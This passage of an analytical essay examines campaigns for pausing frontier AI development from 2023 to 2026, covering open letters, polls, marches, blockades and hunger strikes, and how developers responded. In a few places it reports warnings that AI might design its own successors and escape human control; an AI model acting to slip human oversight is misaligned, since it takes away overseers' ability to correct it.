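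Unlike the institute, Yudkowsky had proposed a penalty large enough to change the prisoner's dilemma. But only governments could impose it. The ban he wanted would also have hurt the developers far more than a six-month delay, so no company was likely to accept it voluntarily.

A united set of critics would probably not have moved the developers. Altman, Pichai and the others had objected mainly that the pause was badly defined or impossible to enforce, and those objections would have applied whatever Gebru or Yudkowsky thought. The developers also did not agree to the transparency that Gebru and her co-authors wanted. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained that September that no major technology company had committed to transparency about its training data. Disclosure also carried risks for the developers, since it could help competitors and give copyright holders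 grounds to sue.

The disagreement may have mattered more among possible allies. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published the view of its managing director, Sarah Myers West, that the letter distracted from the regulation and enforcement needed at the time. A legislator seeking expert advice in April 2023 could find respected experts who wanted a short pause, a permanent ban, or stricter rules for existing products. Häggström thought people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones should work together against the leading developers, since neither group was getting what it wanted.

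### Did the letter change the debate instead?

By the time the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute was measuring the letter's success differently. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk and listed what had happened since: the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, the White House had called emergency meetings, and polls had shown widespread public concern. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had signed the letter, said he had supported it to make experts' fears known and had found the public's response "mindblowing".

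Six months later, Aguirre also cited President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit, and the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act. Axios had similarly concluded in September 2023 that the organisers had failed to win a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down. It also noted that Aguirre had subtly changed the goal by placing his hopes in the British summit.

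The pause letter did have some influence on politicians. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published an open letter that distanced them from the institute's more alarmist claims but agreed that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They asked for a world summit on it. US senators also discussed the proposed pause at the Senate hearing in May. In both cases politicians referred to the campaign directly, which is better evidence of its influence than the order of events.

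The letter's share of the credit is much harder to work out. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the letter. ChatGPT had reached a mass audience in the winter of 2022–23, and GPT-4 came out two weeks before the letter. Either release could have led to hearings and summits without any campaign. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and more than 350 others also supported the extinction statement that Altman signed at the end of May (Goudarzi, 2023). Politicians may have paid more attention to a warning from the people building the technology. The pause letter may have made it easier for those people to speak up, but there is little evidence either way.

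The measures were also much weaker than the pause the letter had called for. Biden's order required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, several times the estimated size of GPT-4's, and to share the results of safety tests. It did not forbid any training run, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Bletchley Declaration committed governments to cooperate but imposed nothing on companies. When the White House obtained voluntary safety promises from the developers in the summer of 2023, Aguirre told Axios that they were "not nearly up to the task".

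Marcus was the least satisfied of the signatories whom the institute quoted in September. He said there had been a lot of talk and many photo opportunities, but no new laws had passed. The AI Act later addressed part of that complaint. Even so, Aguirre concluded in 2024 that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside because the companies were mainly committed to speed.

### What the polls measured

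Two polls by the think tank Rethink Priorities, which covered different questions, are often useful to people who argue that the public supported the letter. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April, about two weeks after the letter became public. They estimated that 51 per cent of adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25 per cent would oppose it.

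The higher figure, 59 per cent, is the share of adults who agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction. It comes from a poll of 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June, reported in Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023). Someone can agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority without wanting any company to stop training.

Support for a pause depended somewhat on how the question was worded. The polling company YouGov had found 58 to 61 per cent in favour. One version of its question mentioned that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas Elsey and Moss told respondents only that some had signed and others disagreed. They thought this more neutral wording might explain why they found less support than YouGov. In every version, supporters clearly outnumbered opponents.

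None of these polls can show that the letter changed anyone's mind, because no one had asked about a pause before the institute proposed it. A rough comparison is possible for regulation. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55 per cent of Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In April, Elsey and Moss found 70 per cent support on a very similar question. The increase would fit a shift towards the letter's view, but answers to another question in both surveys moved the other way. The share of respondents who expected AI to do more good than harm was 9 per cent in January and 48 per cent in April.

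Americans probably did not become so much more hopeful about AI during three months of alarming headlines. Elsey and Moss suggested that Monmouth's description of AI as computers that can think for themselves may have frightened people, and their own survey also offered a wider range of answers. If differences like these could move one result by 39 points, the 15-point rise in support for regulation is not good evidence of the letter's influence.

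The opinions were also weakly held. In April, 72 per cent of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives, and 4 per cent considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 per cent chose nuclear war. Elsey and Moss warned that, because the subject was so unfamiliar, some respondents might be giving "pseudo-opinions", answers they had made up when asked. People who tell a pollster that training should stop but keep using ChatGPT put little pressure on a developer.

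The public may also prefer regulation to a halt. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that they preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking directly about extinction will not build the kind of movement that can demand action. If so, the institute could win agreement with its warnings for years without gaining many people prepared to act on them.

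### Four times as many names

In October 2025 the institute tried again with a Statement on Superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people). Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the statement called for a ban on developing such systems until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement also made strong public support a condition for lifting the ban.

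The new list of signatories was longer and politically broader than the first. Besides Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, it included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. Hardin (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, also lists Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The institute counted almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the month and listed 134,015 in August 2026, more than four times the pause letter's total.

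The signatures would give the institute little leverage over a developer even if every signatory were a customer. If all 134,015 signatories paid $20 a month for ChatGPT and then cancelled, OpenAI would lose about $32 million a year, a small sum compared with what its investors have put in. Many signatories probably pay nothing, and the statement does not ask them to cancel anything.

The superintelligence statement also requires less of developers in the short run than the pause letter did. The letter called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than the best one at the time. The statement has no deadline and gives no criterion for telling when a training run is about to produce superintelligence, so a developer could argue that its next model will fall short of that and continue as before. Without a deadline, there is also no date on which the campaign can be said to have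 failed.

Unlike a voluntary pause, a legal prohibition could be enforced by a government against every company under its authority. That would address the prisoner's dilemma, at least within one country. A politician who sees both Bannon and Rice among the signatories may also conclude that supporting a ban is less risky than it looks. But legislatures would still have to pass a ban, and by October 2026 no government had enacted one.

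The number of signatories matters much less to a developer than what they can do. OpenAI's staff had leverage when the board dismissed Altman because the company could not easily have replaced them. "Pacing the Frontier", a call for government help with the tools for a possible slowdown, differs from the 2025 statement in what its signatories can do. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had both signed it.

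## Marches and pickets for a pause, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, a new group called PauseAI held its first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Lawful protests for a pause have continued in Europe and the United States, drawing between a dozen and a few hundred people. The groups behind them mostly march, hold up banners and make speeches, though other protesters have blocked entrances or gone on hunger strike.

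### What each group wants, and from whom

PauseAI, founded by the Dutch software developer Joep Meindertsma, wants governments to sign a binding treaty that halts development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. Its leaders do not expect any company to stop by itself, and they agree that a unilateral pause would not be a lasting solution. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in the United States, is a separate organisation with its own leaders.

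Stop the AI Race, led by former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, wants the head of every major AI company to publicly commit to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". This is the only demand on the group's website, according to Financial Express (2026).

Irreplaceable, whose slogan is "Freeze AI Now", is the newest of the groups. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and trade unions founded it, and it launched in August 2026 to press Congress for federal law. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists eighteen partners, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race. These partners could bring in many people who know little about how AI is developed, but they also bring other grievances, such as lost jobs and data centres' water use.

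### From a treaty to a safety report

PauseAI picketed OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 13 May 2024. KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* reports that the group wanted to halt models more powerful than ChatGPT but leave routine AI products alone. That threshold was even vaguer than the pause letter's, because OpenAI kept upgrading ChatGPT. Some protesters used signs to urge engineers to quit.

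The picket also targeted governments, which were due to meet in Seoul the following week for a summit on AI. Meindertsma said the people attending the summit were the only ones with the power to stop the race. OpenAI did not respond to KQED's request for comment. On the day of the picket, it announced a faster model with new audio and video abilities.

The Seoul summit produced no pause, but Google and other developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Google promised to test its models before deploying them, to be open about the testing, and to disclose whether outsiders such as governments had taken part. A year later PauseAI based a much narrower demand on these promises.

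On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a safety report. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, on 16 April Google relabelled essentially the same model as a preview and published a model card, a short document on how a model works and how its developer tested it. On 28 April it added a mention of external testers but did not name them.

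PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June 2025, in what it called its biggest protest yet (PauseAI, 2025). It asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of their tests. PauseAI's long-term goal was still a moratorium, but none of these requests would have delayed a training run.

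On 29 August the group's British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, with the same requests. The branch's volunteers had emailed their members of parliament asking them to sign. The press counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, while PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, possibly because three signed late. Some of the 63 are from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

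A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that the company was keeping its public commitments. The spokesperson said outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5 just as they checked the company's other models. According to PauseAI, Google had earlier refused to tell Fortune whether any government was involved. But TIME, in *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, found that the institute had not had access to the model before its release. Google's answer to Nolan did not define deployment or give a timetable.

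Google published a longer report on the model in late June, around the time of the protest. It had promised that report in May, so the protest probably did not cause it. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named several outside testers, including the institute. That partly met one of PauseAI's requests, but no public evidence shows whether the protest or the letter contributed.

The requests to Google help test whether demands that are easier to meet do better. Reporting on tests already done is much easier than halting a training run, and Google had already promised to do it. Yet the protest and the letter only got Google to name one tester. Luders's theory that a target with little to lose either way follows local custom may explain why. Safety reporting among AI developers was generally poor that spring, so Google could fall short of its promise without standing out. Nolan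 notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

The requests may also have been harder for Google to meet than they looked. If the institute had tested the model only after its release, a full list of testers and dates would have embarrassed the company.

### The marches of 2026

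On 28 February 2026 PauseAI and groups concerned with AI's present harms marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Futurism's *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense* covered the march alongside protests against OpenAI's military work. That work first drew demonstrators to the company's headquarters in February 2024.

Stop the AI Race held its first San Francisco march three weeks later, prompted by a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the dangers of more capable models. Since 2023 the policy had included a pledge to pause if Anthropic's safeguards fell behind. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Under the new rules, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

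Campaigners had lost the closest thing to a unilateral pause that any frontier developer had promised. When they marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI on 21 March, they asked each company to promise a pause that depended on the others, rather than asking for the earlier promise back.

On 11 July protesters marched again, this time from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) records the route in photographs. According to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, the organisers wanted a pause that would let people keep using existing systems, require Chinese developers to stop too, and move researchers from building larger models to safety work and narrower applications.

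The specific demand attracted at least one marcher, the novelist Robin Sloan, who wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. Many of the others had broader complaints. Financial Express reports that marchers also objected to rising rents, job cuts and environmental damage, and some of their signs read "Stop slop", referring to low-quality AI output.

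By September the organisers had widened their demands and were addressing them to more people. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that on 17 September they called for a global treaty and urged employees of both companies to leave. They ended at City Hall, where they wanted the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency, though a city has little say over training runs in data centres elsewhere.

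Irreplaceable's walkout followed on 20 October, with rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses. Another march was due on 14 November.

| Date | Protest | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 13 May 2024 | PauseAI at OpenAI, San Francisco | About a dozen (KQED) |
| Monday 30 June 2025 | PauseAI at Google DeepMind, London | No head count; 100 people signed up beforehand (PauseAI) |
| Saturday 28 February 2026 | PauseAI and others, London | Hundreds (Futurism); 300 by PauseAI's own count |
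| Saturday 21 March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Nearly 200 according to Trazzi; "dozens" outside Anthropic (Republic World) |
| Saturday 11 July 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Over 200 (Hindustan Times); about 400 (Financial Express) |
| Thursday 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Dozens (Africanews) |
| Tuesday 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable, nationwide | About two dozen at OpenAI (KQED) |

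Republic World (2026) gives the lower figure for the March crowd, but it described the gathering at the first stop, so more people may have joined along the way. The two July figures are compatible if "over 200" was a cautious minimum.

The largest crowds came on Saturdays, when supporters were free but most of the employees they hoped to persuade were presumably at home. On working days, when staff were more likely to be in the office, the protests in San Francisco drew dozens of people at most.

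### A promise that depends on rivals

Trazzi's demand addresses Sundar Pichai's 2023 objection that one company would achieve little by stopping alone. In the invented example used earlier, a developer loses $500 million in sales if it delays a model alone, but $40 million if every rival delays too. A chief executive who makes the conditional promise risks losing only the $40 million, and only if the rivals do stop.

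In the two-company stag hunt, suppose company A promises to pause if B makes the same promise. If B refuses, both keep training and A still gets 2 points, instead of the 0 it would get by pausing alone. If B agrees, both pause and A gets 4. A cannot lose by promising, as long as each company can see what the other is doing.

If the companies can train in secret, the old problem returns. Once both have promised to pause, A must decide whether to keep its promise without being sure that B is keeping its own. Pausing is then better for A only if A thinks the chance that B is keeping its promise is above two thirds, the same threshold as without any promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would want to cheat even if it trusted B completely. The conditional promise therefore removes the risk of going first in public, but the companies still need verification, and perhaps penalties, to sustain a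 pause.

The promise could still take away a leading developer's advantage or raise problems under competition law, and investors might ask what would happen to revenue during a halt. But these drawbacks are much smaller than those of stopping alone, and some would arise only if a joint pause became likely.

An executive who thinks Chinese developers will never stop can promise to stop if they do, without expecting to have to keep the promise. A company can also withdraw a pledge that becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic had just done with one in its own policy. If all the chief executives had agreed to Trazzi's demand in March, campaigners could have quoted their statements against them but would have had no way to enforce them. The statements might still have been useful, because they would have shown governments that there were parties willing to join a negotiated pause and identified anyone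 who held out.

No chief executive made the promise in the form Trazzi asked for. Financial Express reported in July that the companies had not directly responded to the group's demands. The group's website cited a January 2026 interview in which a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause and he replied, "I think so." That was friendlier than anything Pichai had said in 2023. But Hassabis answered two months before the first San Francisco march, and his answer did not commit Google to anything.

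### What Anthropic and OpenAI wrote

Anthropic came closer in June with *When AI builds itself*, which described how far its model Claude had taken over the company's engineering work, including writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May 2026. The company warned that AI might eventually design its own successors without human help, and that people could then lose control of it.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* dates the post to 4 June and quotes Anthropic's view that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". heise online's *Skynet scenario* contains the sentence closest to the marchers' demand. Anthropic wrote that if systems for a global brake on AI existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided the other leading developers verifiably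 did the same. According to an excerpt in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to take part.

OpenAI followed about a week later with an essay by Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They proposed international coordination to make joint action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed". In that passage they described what the world should be able to do, but did not commit OpenAI to any action if its rivals stopped.

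Stop the AI Race's organisers answered that an expectation is not a commitment. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, went further in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, arguing that neither company had called for a pause and that both used vague language to please worried and enthusiastic audiences at once. It quoted Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who told CNN when asked about slowing down, "We're going to keep building it."

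The campaigners read the text correctly. A company that expects to pause can later say its expectations have changed, and Anthropic had added the condition that the systems for a global brake must exist first. But the difference between an expectation and a commitment is smaller than it sounds if the company can rewrite the commitment, and Anthropic's position had moved. ControlAI itself recalls that two years earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a pause the most extreme version of an extreme position.

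The protesters probably did not cause the change. Anthropic's post came about eleven weeks after they had stood outside its office, and it set a condition similar to theirs, that rivals pause too. But that idea was not new in March. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had called for all key actors to pause together, and Hassabis had discussed a collective pause in January. Anthropic based its argument on data about its own models, and no public evidence connects the post's wording to the marches.

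The timing may have other explanations. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the week before, and that some observers suspected it of seeking publicity. Gary Marcus made the same charge in Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, saying that the company wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. This is plausible but unproven. Claims about powerful technology may attract investors, but saying that the company might stop developing it is a less obvious way to do so.

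Pressure from the companies' own employees is easier to document. On 28 July, staff of the leading developers published the Pacing the Frontier letter. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The letter was easy to endorse because it did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories two days later, at least three times the highest estimate for the July march. Some people who worked in AI had joined that march, but there is no sign that it led to the letter.

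By September executives were making the protesters' argument. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI leaders who wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. On 12 September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve. The visible influence in this case ran from the developers to the protesters. Irreplaceable quoted Amodei's sentence on the web page for its October walkout, along with one by Altman about losing control to AI.

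### Why the protests cost the companies little

A Saturday march past an AI company does not disrupt its business. Its models keep running in distant data centres, subscribers can still use them, and researchers return to the same work on Monday. The students who sat at lunch counters in 1960, by contrast, took seats that stores needed for paying customers. If all 400 people in the highest estimate for July had cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, the companies together would have lost $96,000 a year.

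The marchers also treated all the developers alike, which was fair because the demand applied to all of them. But this gave customers who supported the demand no company to switch to, since no developer had agreed to it. If one chief executive had agreed, campaigners could have urged customers and job applicants to favour that company, and the others would have risked losing customers and applicants to it.

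Losing employees would hurt the companies more. In May 2024 and again in September 2026, protesters asked staff to quit. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The protesters wanted departures like this, but his came nine days before their September march, and there is no evidence that earlier marches persuaded him. One resignation also puts far less pressure on a company than the threat of mass resignations that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. Irreplaceable called its October event outside OpenAI a walkout, but the participants were activists, not employees.

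The companies' reputations were more vulnerable. The September march passed Dreamforce, a business software conference that had brought about 43,000 people to San Francisco and whose speakers included Altman and Amodei. Many of those visitors presumably worked for firms that buy AI. But only dozens of people marched, and both men had already warned in public, as the protesters did, that AI could escape human control.

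Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher who marched in July, also expected little from the companies. She told the San Francisco Chronicle that demonstrations alone might not be enough but could lead people to contact their elected representatives.

### PauseAI's case for building a movement

PauseAI's leaders hold protests mainly to show politicians that a body of voters cares about AI, so they would say that the burden on developers is the wrong measure. In their account, a legislator may not act even after an expert persuades her that advanced AI is dangerous, because industry lobbyists push the other way and her constituents never mention the subject. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them after their February 2026 conference in Brussels but asked for more public support.

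PauseAI thinks a treaty needs visible public backing, agreement among experts, political will in several major powers, a technical plan, and an organisation ready to act when some event makes politicians willing to listen. It leaves the expert agreement and the technical plan largely to others. It recruits and trains volunteers even when no decision is near because, after an accident or an alarming new model, politicians might be willing to act for only a few weeks, which is too short a time to build a movement from nothing.

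This is a reasonable theory, and it suits a pause better than a march on an office does, because a government can enforce a halt on every developer in its territory.

It also has some support in the record. The 60 or so parliamentarians signed the letter to Hassabis after volunteers wrote to them, so organised constituents can at least get politicians to sign a modest request. PauseAI has groups in more than fifteen countries and says it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, a tiny sum compared with any developer's budget. Its small size is one reason not to conclude much from its failure so far. Its leaders think that ten times the money would let them build a large movement within two years, though they made that estimate in an appeal for funds.

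Politicians risk almost nothing by signing a letter to Google, however, whereas voting to halt a growing industry could sacrifice jobs, investment and perhaps military advantage. PauseAI has shown that it can get politicians to sign letters, but it is much less clear that the same methods will win their votes for a halt. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, but introducing a bill is far from passing a law, and both men were already critics of large technology companies.

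A treaty would also have to survive rivalry between states. In *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), the Internet Governance Project doubts that the United States, China and other powers would trust one another enough to stop, or to open their computing facilities to foreign inspectors. Even if inspectors caught a large country cheating, it argues, the others could not force it to comply. PauseAI replies that nobody tries to stop the race partly because people believe nobody can. That may be true of some politicians, but PauseAI does not explain what the other signatories would do if a nuclear power broke the treaty.

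Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the movement for a nuclear freeze. On 12 June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand that the United States and the Soviet Union stop adding to their arsenals, and Irreplaceable credits them with helping to pull both governments back from the brink. Historians still disagree about how much the protesters contributed to later arms control. The comparison supports PauseAI's choice of target, since the freeze campaigners took their demand to governments rather than waiting for missile manufacturers to agree among themselves. The crowd in Central Park was about 2,500 times the highest estimate for the July march, which suggests the scale that such pressure may require.

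## Blockades and hunger strikes at company offices

A blockade needs only a handful of people and a hunger strike needs one, so both suit a movement too small for large rallies. Since 2024 a few activists have used them against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hoping to interrupt the companies' work or shame their leaders into responding. The protests have so far been much harder on the activists than on the companies.

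### Stop AI and the padlocked door

Stop AI grew out of a dispute within PauseAI. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) recounts that Guido Reichstadter, who had a long record of civil disobedience, came to San Francisco in 2024 after meeting another activist through PauseAI. Both wanted to draw attention to the dangers of superhuman AI by breaking the law peacefully, which PauseAI does not allow. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had kicked them out (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). They founded Stop AI in 2024.

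The group wants a permanent, international ban on AI development, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Its speakers sometimes ask only for an end to work on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Either demand would require OpenAI to give up the technology it exists to build.

Members of Stop AI blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices several times. An activist quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* dated these actions from October to February (2024–25). The best-documented one was on 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, protesters chained and padlocked the front door and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police. Officers told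 the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

One of the Stop AI defendants was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties. Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco* reports that she was due to stand trial in December 2025 with Reichstadter and a third defendant, but the court postponed the case. Police had just booked Reichstadter into jail for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Kaufmyn's case reached a jury in 2026 and was the first trial of a Stop AI member in San Francisco.

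Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the 2023 pause letter, testified for her about how hard it is to guarantee that future AI systems will be safe. The jury convicted her on all four misdemeanour counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes the AI researcher David Krueger as saying that the jurors rejected the necessity defence. Their reasons are not public, but a California defendant who pleads necessity must show, among other things, that she had no adequate lawful alternative, which is hard to show when police have just offered the sidewalk as an alternative.

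The judge dismissed the business-interference count on free speech grounds. He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, which credits reduced to seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. She began her jail term on 14 August 2026. International Business Times UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* calls hers the first jail sentence linked to an anti-AI protest.

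By then Stop AI was losing interest in the companies. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the group was turning to the legislators in San Francisco's City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

### What a blocked door stops

The padlock on OpenAI's front door did not interrupt any known training run. Like the marches, the blockade did not affect the company's distant data centres, and engineers who were locked out could supervise the work there from home. The blockade also took place on a Saturday, as the largest marches did.

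A weekday blockade would have been more of a nuisance, but it still would have cost the company little. If, to use invented numbers, it stopped 500 employees from working for two hours and each employee's time were worth $300 an hour, the company would lose $300,000. In the earlier invented example, a developer lost $500 million in sales by delaying its next model while its competitors did not. Activists would have to repeat the blockade more than 1,600 times before refusing that delay cost the developer as much as agreeing to it.

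The prosecution gave Stop AI another way to put pressure on OpenAI. In November 2025 a member of the defence team handed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. If the court had upheld it, Altman would have had to answer questions under oath about whether he thought his company's work could kill people. Few chief executives would welcome that, and his answers might have been useful in other lawsuits. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that the court quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn hoped to have it reissued.

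People who live near a proposed data centre are better placed than Stop AI's members to obstruct a developer's computing. The developer or its cloud supplier needs land, permits and electricity, and a local authority can often refuse at least one of these. Common Dreams (2026) describes communities that have fought construction because of the water and energy the buildings would use. Most of these residents want to keep a building out of their town, however, and the company can look for another town.

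### The occupation in Washington

On Monday 10 August 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs that said "OpenAI bought my Senator". The police cleared the lobby after two hours. For *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, Wilkins (2026) obtained the police incident report, which records 13 arrests for unlawful entry.

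The organisers were the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, which Wilkins describes as an anti-AI organisation. They were concerned more with politics and livelihoods than with extinction. A student organiser, Raya Gupta, spoke of jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections that "keep getting bought by Big Tech". According to Common Dreams, observers expected Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry, to spend $200 million on the midterm elections, and OpenAI had lobbied to stop states from writing their own AI rules.

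The occupation was part of a campaign in more than 20 states that called on politicians to "Dump Big Tech". That demand suits the tactic better than Stop AI's does. The students could succeed without hurting OpenAI, by making its money embarrassing to politicians who benefit from it and have to face voters. The lobbying office was a sensible place to protest because the company meets lawmakers there. But Congress was in its August recess, so the occupation was less likely to disrupt the lobbying itself. OpenAI announced no change in response to the arrests or the banner.

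### Two hunger strikes

A hunger strike works by making someone else responsible for the striker's life. In July 1909 the suffragette Marion Wallace Dunlop refused food in Holloway prison in London, and the authorities released her after 91 hours rather than risk her death in their custody. The men who stopped eating outside AI companies in September 2025 were free to leave, so the companies could more easily treat the fast as the strikers' own responsibility.

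Reichstadter began his hunger strike on 1 September outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, where he set up a folding chair and took only electrolytes and vitamins. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) quotes his call for the company's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions". If Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would not stop, Reichstadter wanted an explanation from him in person. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he said in Futurism's *Defiance AI-o*.

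He got neither, and after 30 days without a response from Amodei he gave up because, as he later told a press conference, his "body was beginning to shut down". UnHerd reports that he had left Stop AI in August amid internal disputes, so the protest was apparently his own rather than the group's. However, Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with the group the following year.

Amodei's silence is informative because the smaller request, a conversation on the pavement, would have taken an hour and delayed no model. It would not have required Anthropic to make a new concession that AI could be catastrophic, since Amodei had already signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. He may have worried about his safety, or about encouraging others to starve themselves for a meeting. A simpler explanation is that ignoring Reichstadter also did the company almost no harm. Luders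 expects a target with little to lose either way to follow custom, and chief executives do not customarily meet people who picket their offices.

Michaël Trazzi started his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London on 5 September, in support of Reichstadter. Another activist, Denys Sheremet, also fasted there. In his opening statement, posted as *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi asked the company's managers, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race to more powerful AI. Within days he had narrowed this to a single request. In an open letter quoted in Dazed, he asked Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive, to promise publicly that DeepMind would pause if its Chinese and Western rivals did too.

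Trazzi was still fasting on 9 September, which he counted as day five. Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind* reports that he stopped on medical advice, though accounts differ on when. Hassabis had not made the promise.

The strikes had a clearer effect on other activists than on the companies. Reichstadter's fast inspired the two men in London, and Trazzi later organized the San Francisco marches around the demand he had chosen while fasting. He might have chosen a vaguer demand without the strike.

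### What Hassabis said at Davos

Accounts of the campaign differ on when Hassabis replied about a collective pause. He replied in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos. A newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, dated 23 January 2026 and quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), places the interview in that week, so Hassabis spoke more than four months after Trazzi began his strike.

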